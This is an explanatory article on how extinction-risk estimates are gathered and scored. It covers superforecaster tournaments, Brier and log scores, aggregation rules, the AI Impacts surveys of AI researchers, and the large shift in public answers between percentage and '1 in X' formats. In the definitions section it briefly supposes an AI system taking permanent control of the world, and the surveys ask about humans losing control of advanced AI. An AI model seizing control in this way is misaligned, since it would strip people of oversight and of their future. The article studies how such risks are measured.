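# How Experts and Superforecasters Are Asked for Extinction-Risk Estimates, and How the Design Changes the Answer

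## Why the probability of extinction is hard to ask for and hard to score

Researchers mostly estimate the chance of human extinction by asking people. In a planned procedure called elicitation, they choose a group, ask it a question, collect the answers as probabilities and combine them into one number, such as a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that people who argue over policy on artificial intelligence or engineered diseases already assume some level of risk but seldom state it. A written set of forecasts at least lets them see where they differ.

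Scientists can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact or a very large volcanic eruption by counting past events and working out a yearly frequency. No such count exists for an AI system or an engineered pathogen that kills everyone, so a probability for one of those expresses a person's degree of belief, which may change with new evidence. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, cite the astronomer Carl Sagan's complaint that apocalyptic predictions "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". They collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard, based on methods ranging from opinion polls to statistical arguments about humanity's place in its own history, and found no method that was best for every purpose.

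In most other fields, researchers can learn whose forecasts to trust by waiting for the outcomes of many questions. With extinction, this check fails in several ways, some obvious and some that become clear only when you do the arithmetic.

### Three kinds of disaster

Extinction means the end of the human species, but a forecasting question needs a test for whether it has happened. The tournament that Karger's institute ran in 2022 counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes, this means a catastrophe could count as extinction even if a few thousand people survived.

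Existential catastrophe is a broader term than extinction. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the scholarship, gives much the same one. It defines an existential risk as one that could prematurely end intelligent life from Earth or permanently destroy most of its potential. A collapse from which civilisation never recovers therefore counts, and so does a permanent tyranny over billions of living people. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers the simplest alternative, which is to define existential catastrophe as human extinction, but rejects it partly because humanity is certain to end eventually.

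Global catastrophe has no settled definition. The 2022 tournament defined it as the death of more than 10% of living people within five years. Perhaps no event in recorded history would qualify. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but both took decades.

These definitions overlap, but they are not strictly nested. A pandemic that killed 15% of humanity in two years, followed by a full recovery, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. An AI system that took permanent control of the world without killing anyone would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one. Extinction through a long fall in the birth rate might not count as a global catastrophe either, because there might never be five years in which a tenth of humanity died. A respondent who has the wrong definition in mind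 is answering a different question, and estimates differ considerably between definitions. In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts (people chosen for knowledge of the risks) put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. The superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts, gave 9% and 1%. The experts' estimate was therefore about twice the superforecasters' for global catastrophe and six times theirs for extinction.

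The period matters as much as the event. If the chance of a disaster is *f* in each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *T* years is

$$1-(1-f)^T$$

A 1% yearly risk compounds to 63.4% over a century. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, contrast this calculation with two shortcuts that people may take without noticing. They may add the yearly risks, which gives 100%, or average them, which gives 1%. Someone who answers 1% for both the year and the century has contradicted themselves, but each answer looks sensible alone, so a survey that asks only one of the two questions will not reveal the contradiction.

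### Where superforecasters came from

The word superforecaster comes from research for the US intelligence agencies. From 2011 to 2015 their research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), sponsored forecasting tournaments called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Five university teams competed to find the best ways to get probability estimates from crowds and combine them. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe their own team, the Good Judgment Project, which won every year. Its thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. At the end of each year, the organisers named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them in teams together for the next year.

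Some people would have reached the top 2% by luck alone, and their accuracy should fall back toward the average on the next year's questions. Mellers and colleagues report that the superforecasters instead stayed accurate year after year. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, a review for the research group AI Impacts, finds some slippage, with roughly 70% keeping their status from one year to the next. Only about 2% would have kept it by luck alone, so the skill is real on either account.

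Superforecasters have shown their skill on a particular kind of question, though. Examples include who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012 and whether a violent incident in the South China Sea in 2013 would kill at least one person. Most questions were about events more than a month but less than a year away. According to Kokotajlo, IARPA also chose the questions so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. He describes the answer scale as 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00, which leaves no option between zero and 1%. Most superforecasters' forecasts of extinction fall in that range.

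The project's leaders tested how finely superforecasters could distinguish between probabilities by rounding their answers to the nearest ten percentage points. Accuracy fell, so the finer differences had carried information. This result doesn't show whether superforecasters can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

There is little evidence on longer-range forecasts. In 2022, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts they had gathered in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years away. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. This is some evidence that expertise can help with forecasts 25 years out, though the researchers acknowledge that the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. They also excluded any variable with a base rate of change under 5% over 25 years, because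 events that rare would have made a poor test, so the study offers no evidence about events that almost never happen.

### Two scores and why they reward honesty

IARPA judged the ACE teams by the Brier score. In the form that Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, use for yes-or-no questions in the same data, the score is

$$(\text{forecast}-\text{outcome})^2$$

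where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% for something that then happens scores 0.09, and the same forecast for something that does not happen scores 0.49. An older version adds the squared errors for "yes" and for "no" and so comes out exactly twice as large, with 2 as the worst score instead of 1. (The Good Judgment Project's published scores are on this doubled scale, on which the best individual of the second year had 0.14 and random guessing 0.53.)

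The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With a minus sign in front, it becomes a penalty, like the Brier score. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome 70% gets a penalty of −ln 0.7, about 0.36, and one who gave it 1% gets 4.6. A forecaster who gave it zero gets an infinite penalty, which no later forecast can offset, whereas the largest Brier penalty is 1 and later questions can make up for it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the logarithmic score for extinction questions partly for this reason and partly because it separates small probabilities better.

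Both scores are proper: a forecaster who wants the best expected score can do no better than to report what they believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Suppose someone believes the chance is *p* and reports *f*. Their expected penalty is

$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2=(f-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when *f* equals *p*. For the logarithmic score the expected penalty is

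$$-p\ln f-(1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

Its slope is zero when *p*/*f* = (1−*p*)/(1−*f*), which again holds only when *f* = *p*. The curve bends upward on both sides, so this is the minimum.

Many natural-looking rules fail this test. One sets the penalty equal to the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. The expected penalty is then *p* + *f*(1 − 2*p*). If the forecaster's belief *p* is below 50%, this falls as the forecast *f* falls, so someone who thought extinction had a 10% chance would do best to report zero.

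### What happens near zero

A proper score makes honesty the best policy, but it does not say by how much. Near zero the answer is: by hardly anything.

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1% and a forecaster reports 1%. The error adds an expected (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, to the forecaster's Brier penalty. If a tournament charged $10,000 for a full Brier point, this tenfold overestimate would cost the forecaster 81 cents on average. Reporting 60% when the true chance is 50% adds an expected 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. Yet the first error may well matter more to a decision-maker. As Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, anyone who multiplies a probability by a cost will get an answer ten times too large from a forecast ten times too large, while using 60% instead of 50% raises the answer by only a fifth.

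The logarithmic score does better. The expected penalty for the same mistake is

$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.01}+0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.99}\approx 0.0067$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This figure also tells a researcher how long it would take to find out who is right. Add up the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores over many questions and the total is the logarithm of how strongly the outcomes favour one of them. Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20, about 3 nats. At 0.0067 nats a question, that takes about 450 questions, all independent of each other and all about events this rare.

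Even then, the evidence against the 1% forecaster would probably consist entirely of events that didn't happen. If the true chance is 0.1%, the odds are nearly two to one that none of the 450 events happens. If one does happen, it counts ten to one in favour of the 1% forecast, and it takes about 250 further non-events to cancel that out. Smaller probabilities need proportionally more questions, so separating a true 0.001% from a forecast of 0.01% takes about 45,000. Karger makes the same point about events with a one-in-a-billion chance. Probably none of them will happen, and nobody will learn whether the person who said 1% or the person who said one in a million was closer.

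Human extinction can happen only once, so there is no set of independent cases to ask about. If it happens, nobody will be left to compute the score or collect the prize. Forecasters can therefore be paid only if it doesn't happen, in which case a forecast of zero gets the best score. Someone who cared only about the prize should answer zero, whatever they believed. The Brier and logarithmic rules are proper on the assumption that both outcomes lead to a payment. A question about 2100 would also settle too late for most of the people who answer it. Designers have looked for rewards that don't depend on the outcome, such as paying forecasters to predict one another's answers.

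People's small probabilities may still be right, but we can judge them only by the forecasters' record on other questions. Psychological research gives some reason for doubt. Karger and colleagues cite an old finding by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people give too much weight to a tiny chance when a question draws their attention to it, and otherwise give it too little or none. Asking about extinction may therefore raise the estimate. Karger himself said of the 2022 estimates that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the truth might lie above both groups' estimates, below them, or between them.

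### From many answers to one

Forecasts of extinction span several powers of ten, so the rule for combining them can matter as much as the forecasts themselves. If five people answer 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 11%.

The median is the middle answer, 1%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 11.2%, and nearly all of it comes from the one person who said 50%. The geometric mean of odds is calculated by converting each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1−*p*), multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root, and converting the result back to a probability, which gives about 0.55%. The same five answers therefore produce 0.55%, 1% or 11.2% depending on the method, and the highest figure is about twenty times the lowest.

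| Rule | The five forecasts | With 0.00001% in place of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% |
| Mean | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.55% | 0.22% |

In the right-hand column, the lowest forecast is a hundred times smaller. The median and the mean stay the same, but the geometric mean of odds drops by more than half. A forecast of exactly zero has odds of zero, which makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other forecasts are. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that 5 of 157 forecasters in the 2022 tournament had put the risk of extinction at zero, and 7 of 163 had done so for extinction through AI. An analyst who wants the geometric mean has to drop those forecasters or replace their zeros with some small number, and the result then depends on the number chosen.

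The Good Judgment Project had strong evidence for pooling on the odds scale. Its best rule averaged forecasts on that scale, then raised the result to a power that the researchers estimated from past questions. A power above 1 moves the group's answer closer to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, on the reasoning that the members together know more than their average shows. This worked on questions with answers between 10% and 90%. In the example above, a power of 1.5 would cut 0.55% to about 0.04%, but there are no resolved extinction questions to test whether that is an improvement.

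The right rule for combining forecasts depends on why forecasters disagree. According to Tetlock and colleagues, if forecasters have much the same information and differ through random error, simple averaging works because the errors cancel. If each forecaster knows something the others don't, they say, a good rule has to estimate how far each person's information has moved them from a common starting point. Disagreement about extinction may well have a third source, which is a difference in basic outlook. In that case, it isn't obvious that any single number represents the group.

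### What the designer has to settle

Anyone seeking estimates of extinction risk must first decide whom to ask. Karger and colleagues expect superforecasters to predict more accurately than specialists. They expect specialists to be better at naming the early signs that a risk is growing, but also more prone to false alarms that fit their own theories. They give only even odds that mixed teams would beat both groups. People who are invited may decline because they find the subject absurd, or because they find it urgent and are too busy working on it.

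The choice of question involves a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions about next year's events resolve in time to score the forecasters but may be only loosely linked to extinction, while questions about 2100 are more relevant but give no feedback. Karger and colleagues want a mix of both. They also want the designer to fix a probability, such as 1% or 0.1%, and the forecaster to name the death toll that goes with it. Forecasters who choose from ready-made ranges, by contrast, infer from the ranges what answers the researcher thinks reasonable.

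Forecasting studies must decide how to reward accuracy and penalise errors. In ACE, volunteers received 150 dollars for taking part, however accurate they were, and the reward for accuracy was a place on a public leaderboard, according to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014). For extinction, some scholars would penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, because a missed extinction is so much worse than a false alarm. Karger and colleagues oppose this. They would keep the forecast honest and let policymakers add their own caution afterwards, because once forecasters have a reason to exaggerate, nobody can tell belief from advocacy. A sceptic could hardly use a forecast that had already been inflated as a precaution.

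It is less clear whether discussion among forecasters improves extinction estimates. In the Good Judgment Project's randomised trials, forecasters in teams beat those who worked alone, by 23% on average according to figures Kokotajlo cites. Team members share facts and correct one another's slips, but they can also persuade one another of the same mistake, so that their errors no longer cancel out. On ACE questions, the outcome exposed such mistakes within months. On extinction questions, a group that has converged on a bad argument looks just like one that has converged on a good argument. Karger and colleagues admit that even superforecasters struggle to keep up the usual safeguards against conformity, such as appointing a devil's advocate.

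The last design choice is how to combine the answers, and researchers should make it before the answers arrive. A researcher who waits can report a headline estimate of either 11% or about half a percent from the same five people's answers.

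## The AI Impacts surveys: thousands of researchers, one questionnaire

The simplest way to get an estimate is to send one questionnaire to a large number of specialists. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has done this four times since 2016 in a series called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Respondents fill in a web form, which takes about 15 minutes. They don't see each other's answers or discuss their reasons, and they aren't paid extra for accuracy.

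The first survey went to everyone who had published at two machine-learning conferences in 2015, and about a fifth replied. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have "extremely bad" consequences, with human extinction as the example. According to Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they've created*, the figure was immediately controversial. Hardly anyone was discussing such a catastrophe in 2016, and the people running the survey were themselves worried about it.

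### Who received the questionnaire

In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML. It got 738 replies, a response rate of about 17%. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) added three more conferences and a journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. About 1,600 addresses didn't work, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people replied (15%).

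AI Impacts had first run a pilot that offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The paid group replied substantially more often, so AI Impacts offered the $50 to everyone. The payment was for taking part and did not depend on the answers.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that invitations went to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. There were 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and 1,580 respondents remained after the analysts removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at these venues.

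The respondents are experts on AI, but most are not experts on extinction risk. A paper at one of these venues shows that someone can do AI research, but they may not have studied extinction risk or be able to forecast it. Only about one in ten called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest, and Grace and colleagues know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents.

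To keep the survey short, AI Impacts shows most questions to a random fraction of the sample, between 5% and 50%, so no respondent sees the whole questionnaire. A question may therefore have only 655 answers in a survey of 2,778 people because most respondents never saw it, not because they skipped it. AI Impacts reports in its methods *FAQ* that, on average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

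### Three versions of the extinction question

In 2023, each respondent got one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half got the general version, and each of the other two versions went to a quarter of respondents.

| What the respondent put a probability on | 2022: answers; median; mean | 2023: answers; median; mean |
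|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it, at any time | 149; 5%; 15.7% | 1,321; 5%; 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 162; 10%; 20.5% | 661; 10%; 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | 655; 5%; 14.4% |

None of these is an estimate of extinction alone. AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction and how much is for a world where humans survive without power. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind.

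The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the general question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%.

The second row of the table looks like a mistake in logic. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together, yet its median was twice as high in both years. No individual contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version, but two random groups from the same population should give similar answers. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 3.2-point gap between the 2023 means is about 2.7 standard errors and the 2022 gap is in the same direction.

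A better explanation is probably the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named. People can judge a specific story to be more likely than the broader event that includes it. The loss-of-control question describes a way AI could end human control of the world, while the general question leaves respondents to think of one themselves.

But the doubled median makes this effect look larger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. In 2023, 51.4% of the loss-of-control group answered 10% or higher, compared with at least 41.2% of each other group, a difference of at most 10.2 percentage points.

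The same caution applies to the main result of the fourth survey. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, the mean of the 1,489 answers was 18.2%. About 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%. Because only 51% of answers were at or above 10%, the combined median would have been lower if two respondents in a hundred had said 5% instead. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10% between the two surveys, so some of the rise may come from a change in who replied.

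Answers to the 100-year version have the same median as answers to the version with no time limit, and a slightly lower mean. This is hard to interpret, because researchers may expect almost all the danger to come within a century, or they may have hardly taken the limit into account.

Another question, in a different format, told respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5% in 2023, but the mean was 9%. Nearly the same people gave mean answers between 14.4% and 19.4% on the three direct questions. If anything, the five-outcome figure should have been higher, because the question assumes very powerful AI and covers other terrible outcomes besides extinction, although a respondent who doesn't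 regard disempowerment as extremely bad could consistently give a lower answer. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes probably made the largest answers smaller.

The two formats also show different trends. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the means for the direct questions hardly moved. A journalist could have cited the same survey to report either that concern had dropped by a third or that nothing had changed.

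A researcher can give extinction a high probability and still worry more about other things. In the fourth survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

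### The same future, decades apart

The questions about timing show much larger effects of wording. AI Impacts asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks a different random group when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. These are the years by which the combined forecasts give a 50% chance:

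| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but the questions differ in other respects. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents have to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about surgeons may well lead them to give a later date. Some people may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

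A second experiment kept the event the same and changed only the form of the answer. Half the respondents got three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take to reach each. The other half got three dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The analysts fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves. The 50% point for all tasks was 17 years away in the group that got probabilities and 34 years away in the group that got dates. If researchers already had a view of how the probability rises over time, both forms would pick out points on the same curve.

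These results suggest that many respondents had no date in mind and worked one out from what the question supplied. The published date of 2047 gives the two forms equal weight, and Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate. Comparisons between years are more reliable because the mix of questions stayed the same. In the 2022 survey, the combined date was 37 years away, further than either group's date in 2023, so the wording didn't cause the move towards earlier dates.

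Respondents probably improvise their answers about extinction too. Answers to the three direct versions of the question agree far more closely than answers to the timing questions, but in all three versions respondents enter a percentage in an empty box. Grace and colleagues cite another study in which a different answer format changed college graduates' estimates of AI risk by nearly six orders of magnitude.

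### The 85% who didn't reply

Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 never took the survey. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the results, suggested that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks, may have ignored the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently from those who took part.

AI Impacts has several replies. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people had little reason to accept or decline because of their views on extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried, the median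 would still be 5%.

Researchers who work on AI safety were probably more eager than others to take part. But there can't have been many of them, since only 10.3% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of those people gave the highest answers in the sample, removing them would lower the median to about the 45th percentile of the current answers, which is still 5% by AI Impacts' figures.

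The group also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as the average invitee, but they made up only a tenth of the researchers. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia also responded less often than average, and those who did respond gave a higher median, 10%. Their underrepresentation would have lowered the overall estimate. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace and colleagues conclude that most groups responded at similar rates.

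None of these checks measures the opinions of people who ignored the email, and the median for the whole field could be below 5% without a massive response bias. On the question with five outcomes, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, or 1.37 respondents for every one who gave less. If the field were evenly split but the more worried half were 1.37 times as likely to reply, the survey would get the same result. Response rates of 17.4% and 12.7% would produce that ratio, and they average out to the 15% that AI Impacts got. If the difference were any larger, most of the field would be below 5%. The response rates of women and the average invitee differed by a larger ratio than 1.37.

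The whole result would be much harder to explain by who chose to reply. In the fourth survey, three quarters of respondents gave at least 1%, if Hanania's quartiles are right. For the median of the field to be below 1%, researchers who would answer at least 1% would have to be more than three times as likely to reply as those who would answer less. That seems unlikely given the vague invitation and the $50 fee. The surveys are therefore good evidence that AI researchers commonly see a risk of at least 1%, but weaker evidence for 5% or 10% in particular.

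Self-selection can be far stronger when people know the subject beforehand. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University that asked an audience almost the same question before the event began. The mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The audience was a different kind of group, chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years later, so self-selection may not explain the whole difference.

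### Knowledge or worry?

AI Impacts also asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023, the median answer to the extinction questions was 9% among those who said "a lot" or "a great deal", and 5% among those who said "a little" or "very little".

The 2023 paper also reports that 71% of the people who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. This more dramatic comparison is best ignored, because the same paper gives a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes in both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%.

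The difference between 9% and 5% may arise because people who have studied the arguments have found reasons for concern that others haven't come across. But people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it, which Grace and colleagues give as a reason not to draw a conclusion either way. Still, the difference is evidence against the idea that researchers give high numbers only because they have never thought about the subject.

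AI Impacts uses the lower figure to show that worried people didn't create the 5% median, and it supports that point well. But the group behind this figure includes people who chose the option "I can't remember thinking about this", and the group's median is the same as the whole sample's. For many respondents, 5% may simply be the number that comes to mind for something unlikely but not absurd.

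A researcher could test whether studying the risk changes people's estimates by randomly assigning some people to study it, then comparing their estimates with those of people who hadn't. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the risk and how likely they considered it in the same survey, so its data can't show whether thinking about the risk made people more worried or worry led them to think about it.

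## One question in two answer formats: from 5% to 1 in 15 million

In the AI Impacts surveys, a change of wording moved the median estimate from 5% to 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger shift when it surveyed the public alongside its 2022 tournament. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when asked for a percentage. The institute later asked the same people to complete the phrase "1 in X", and the median answer was 1 in 15 million.

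### The survey and its follow-up

The institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website where researchers find survey participants. The graduates came largely from the UK and the US and answered some of the tournament's questions, Williams writes in a summary for the institute.

Their percentages looked unremarkable. Their 5% for extinction fell between the superforecasters' 1% and the domain experts' 6%, and their estimate for extinction through AI also fell between the two groups' estimates. In the interview that Luisa Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger told Rodriguez he had at first wondered whether the institute had learned anything from its specialists that random people on the internet couldn't have told it.

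Karger and his colleagues suspected that people who write down a small percentage often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. In the follow-up survey, they therefore showed respondents ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying by lightning during their lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated each risk as "1 in X", filling in their own X.

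| Median estimate for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction through AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

Estimates of global catastrophe fell sharply too. The estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000. In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% risk of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 15 million means about 530.

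The median for AI was a similar share of the median for all causes in both surveys, 40% in the percentage survey and 50% in the follow-up. Respondents may have had some idea of how the two risks compare but almost no idea how large either one is.

Converting percentages into odds keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't change the median by itself, and people must have given different probabilities in the two formats. The medians don't show how many people did. If the answers formed a high cluster and a low cluster of similar size, a few people switching clusters would be enough to move the median from one cluster to the other.

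### Scale, anchors or understanding

One possible cause is the response scale. Someone who sticks to whole percentages can't choose anything between 0 and 1%, whereas someone using the "1 in X" format can make an estimate ten times smaller by adding a zero. People also generally see a 5% chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). A respondent who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might therefore accept 0.1%, but find 1 in 1,000 alarming and choose a smaller probability.

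This effect seems too weak to explain a factor of 750,000. The percentage format also did not prevent tiny answers, since the same public sample gave a median of 0.001% for extinction through AI by 2030. The median for 2050 was 1%, a thousand times higher. Perhaps many respondents dismissed the risk for the next few years but not for 2050, and then chose 1% because it was the smallest convenient whole number.

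A second possibility is anchoring, in which a number that people see beforehand pulls their answers towards it. The list of examples contained several numbers that could have had this effect. In later work, the institute cut the smallest probabilities from the list, and Karger reports that several respondents chose the lowest one left. He isn't sure whether they misjudged the probability or only wanted to say that the risk was very low. In either case, the choice of examples determined their answers, which showed only that they ranked extinction as at least as unlikely as anything on the list.

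People can also struggle to turn an attitude into a number when they answer in percentages. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction and would lean towards a low estimate, then suggested about 15%.

The examples may also have helped people understand small numbers, as the institute had hoped. Karger demonstrated this by asking Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that fatal stings were probably more common and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the right answer was about 1 in 50,000. The example raised her estimate, so reference probabilities don't always push people's answers down. But lightning was an unusually helpful hint because its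 death rate is within a factor of six or so of the rate for stings, and nobody knows which event on a list has a probability that close to that of human extinction.

The institute's design can't separate the effect of the scale from the effect of the examples, because everyone answered first in percentages without examples and later in the "1 in X" format with examples. Repeating the question may also have mattered, since someone who sees it again beside a list of rare events could reasonably infer that the researchers had found the first answer too high.

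### How to tell the causes apart

An experiment could separate the effects of scale and examples by randomly assigning 912 new respondents to six groups of 152. Three groups would answer in percentages and three in the "1 in X" format. For each scale, one group would see no examples, one would see only fairly common events, such as rolling a five with a die, and one would see a list that went down to 1 in 10 million. The examples would use the same scale as the answers, so the percentage group shown that list would read that death by lightning has a probability of about 0.0003%. Each person would answer only once. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, where the institute's result caused some argument, suggested swaps of this kind.

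If the scale caused the drop, the "1 in X" groups would give far lower answers even without examples. If the examples caused it, answers would move towards the examples on both scales. That result would not show whether people had learned from the examples or only anchored on them. To test this, respondents would also need to answer questions with known answers, like the one about stings. If they had learned, their answers should move closer to the truth, whether they had been too high or too low, whereas anchoring would pull answers towards the examples even when the truth lay elsewhere.

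In a post about the institute's plans, Morris proposes testing whether skilled forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. Another proposal is to ask only whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. By 2024 Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was running a large experiment on low and moderate probabilities. Karger said that some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts than others, but that only a few hundred people had taken part and the pattern might not hold.

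Accurate estimates for lightning and bee stings would not guarantee accurate estimates for extinction, which has no known frequency. Karger suggests working up to extinction through intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Forecasters could start from today's frequency, but technology may have changed it by then.

### Whether the specialists are affected too

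The public's answers matter less to policy than those of specialists, who also answered in percentages. One critic on the forum called the result strong evidence of anchoring in both directions, arguing that low examples pull answers down and a percentage box keeps them between 1% and 99%. The critic asked whether the same bias had produced the experts' high estimates of AI risk.

An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to the format's effect, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than educated members of the public. The employee also admitted that the team had spent little time on this effect when designing the tournament, and that its size had surprised them.

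The critic accepted that specialists would be less affected than the public, but pointed out that their estimates could still fall a long way, since the public's fell by a factor of nearly a million. If the new format cut superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by 10,000, the superforecasters' 1% for extinction would become 1 in 100,000 and the experts' 6% would become about 1 in 170,000. Both groups' estimates would have fallen far less than the public's, but the experts' would now be lower than the superforecasters'.

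Some evidence supports the employee's view. Superforecasters' median estimate for extinction through AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, so the percentage format didn't confine them to whole numbers. But they might still have given a different number in another format, and they had earned their reputation on a scale whose smallest step was 1%.

Question format can also affect AI experts' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first AI Impacts survey, reports that whether respondents were asked for dates or probabilities affected their answers to every forecasting question, as it had in pilot studies. In the 2023 survey, this choice changed answers by a factor of two, far less than the public's shift on extinction. But the 2023 survey comparison involved a different kind of question, and neither version showed respondents a list of rare events.

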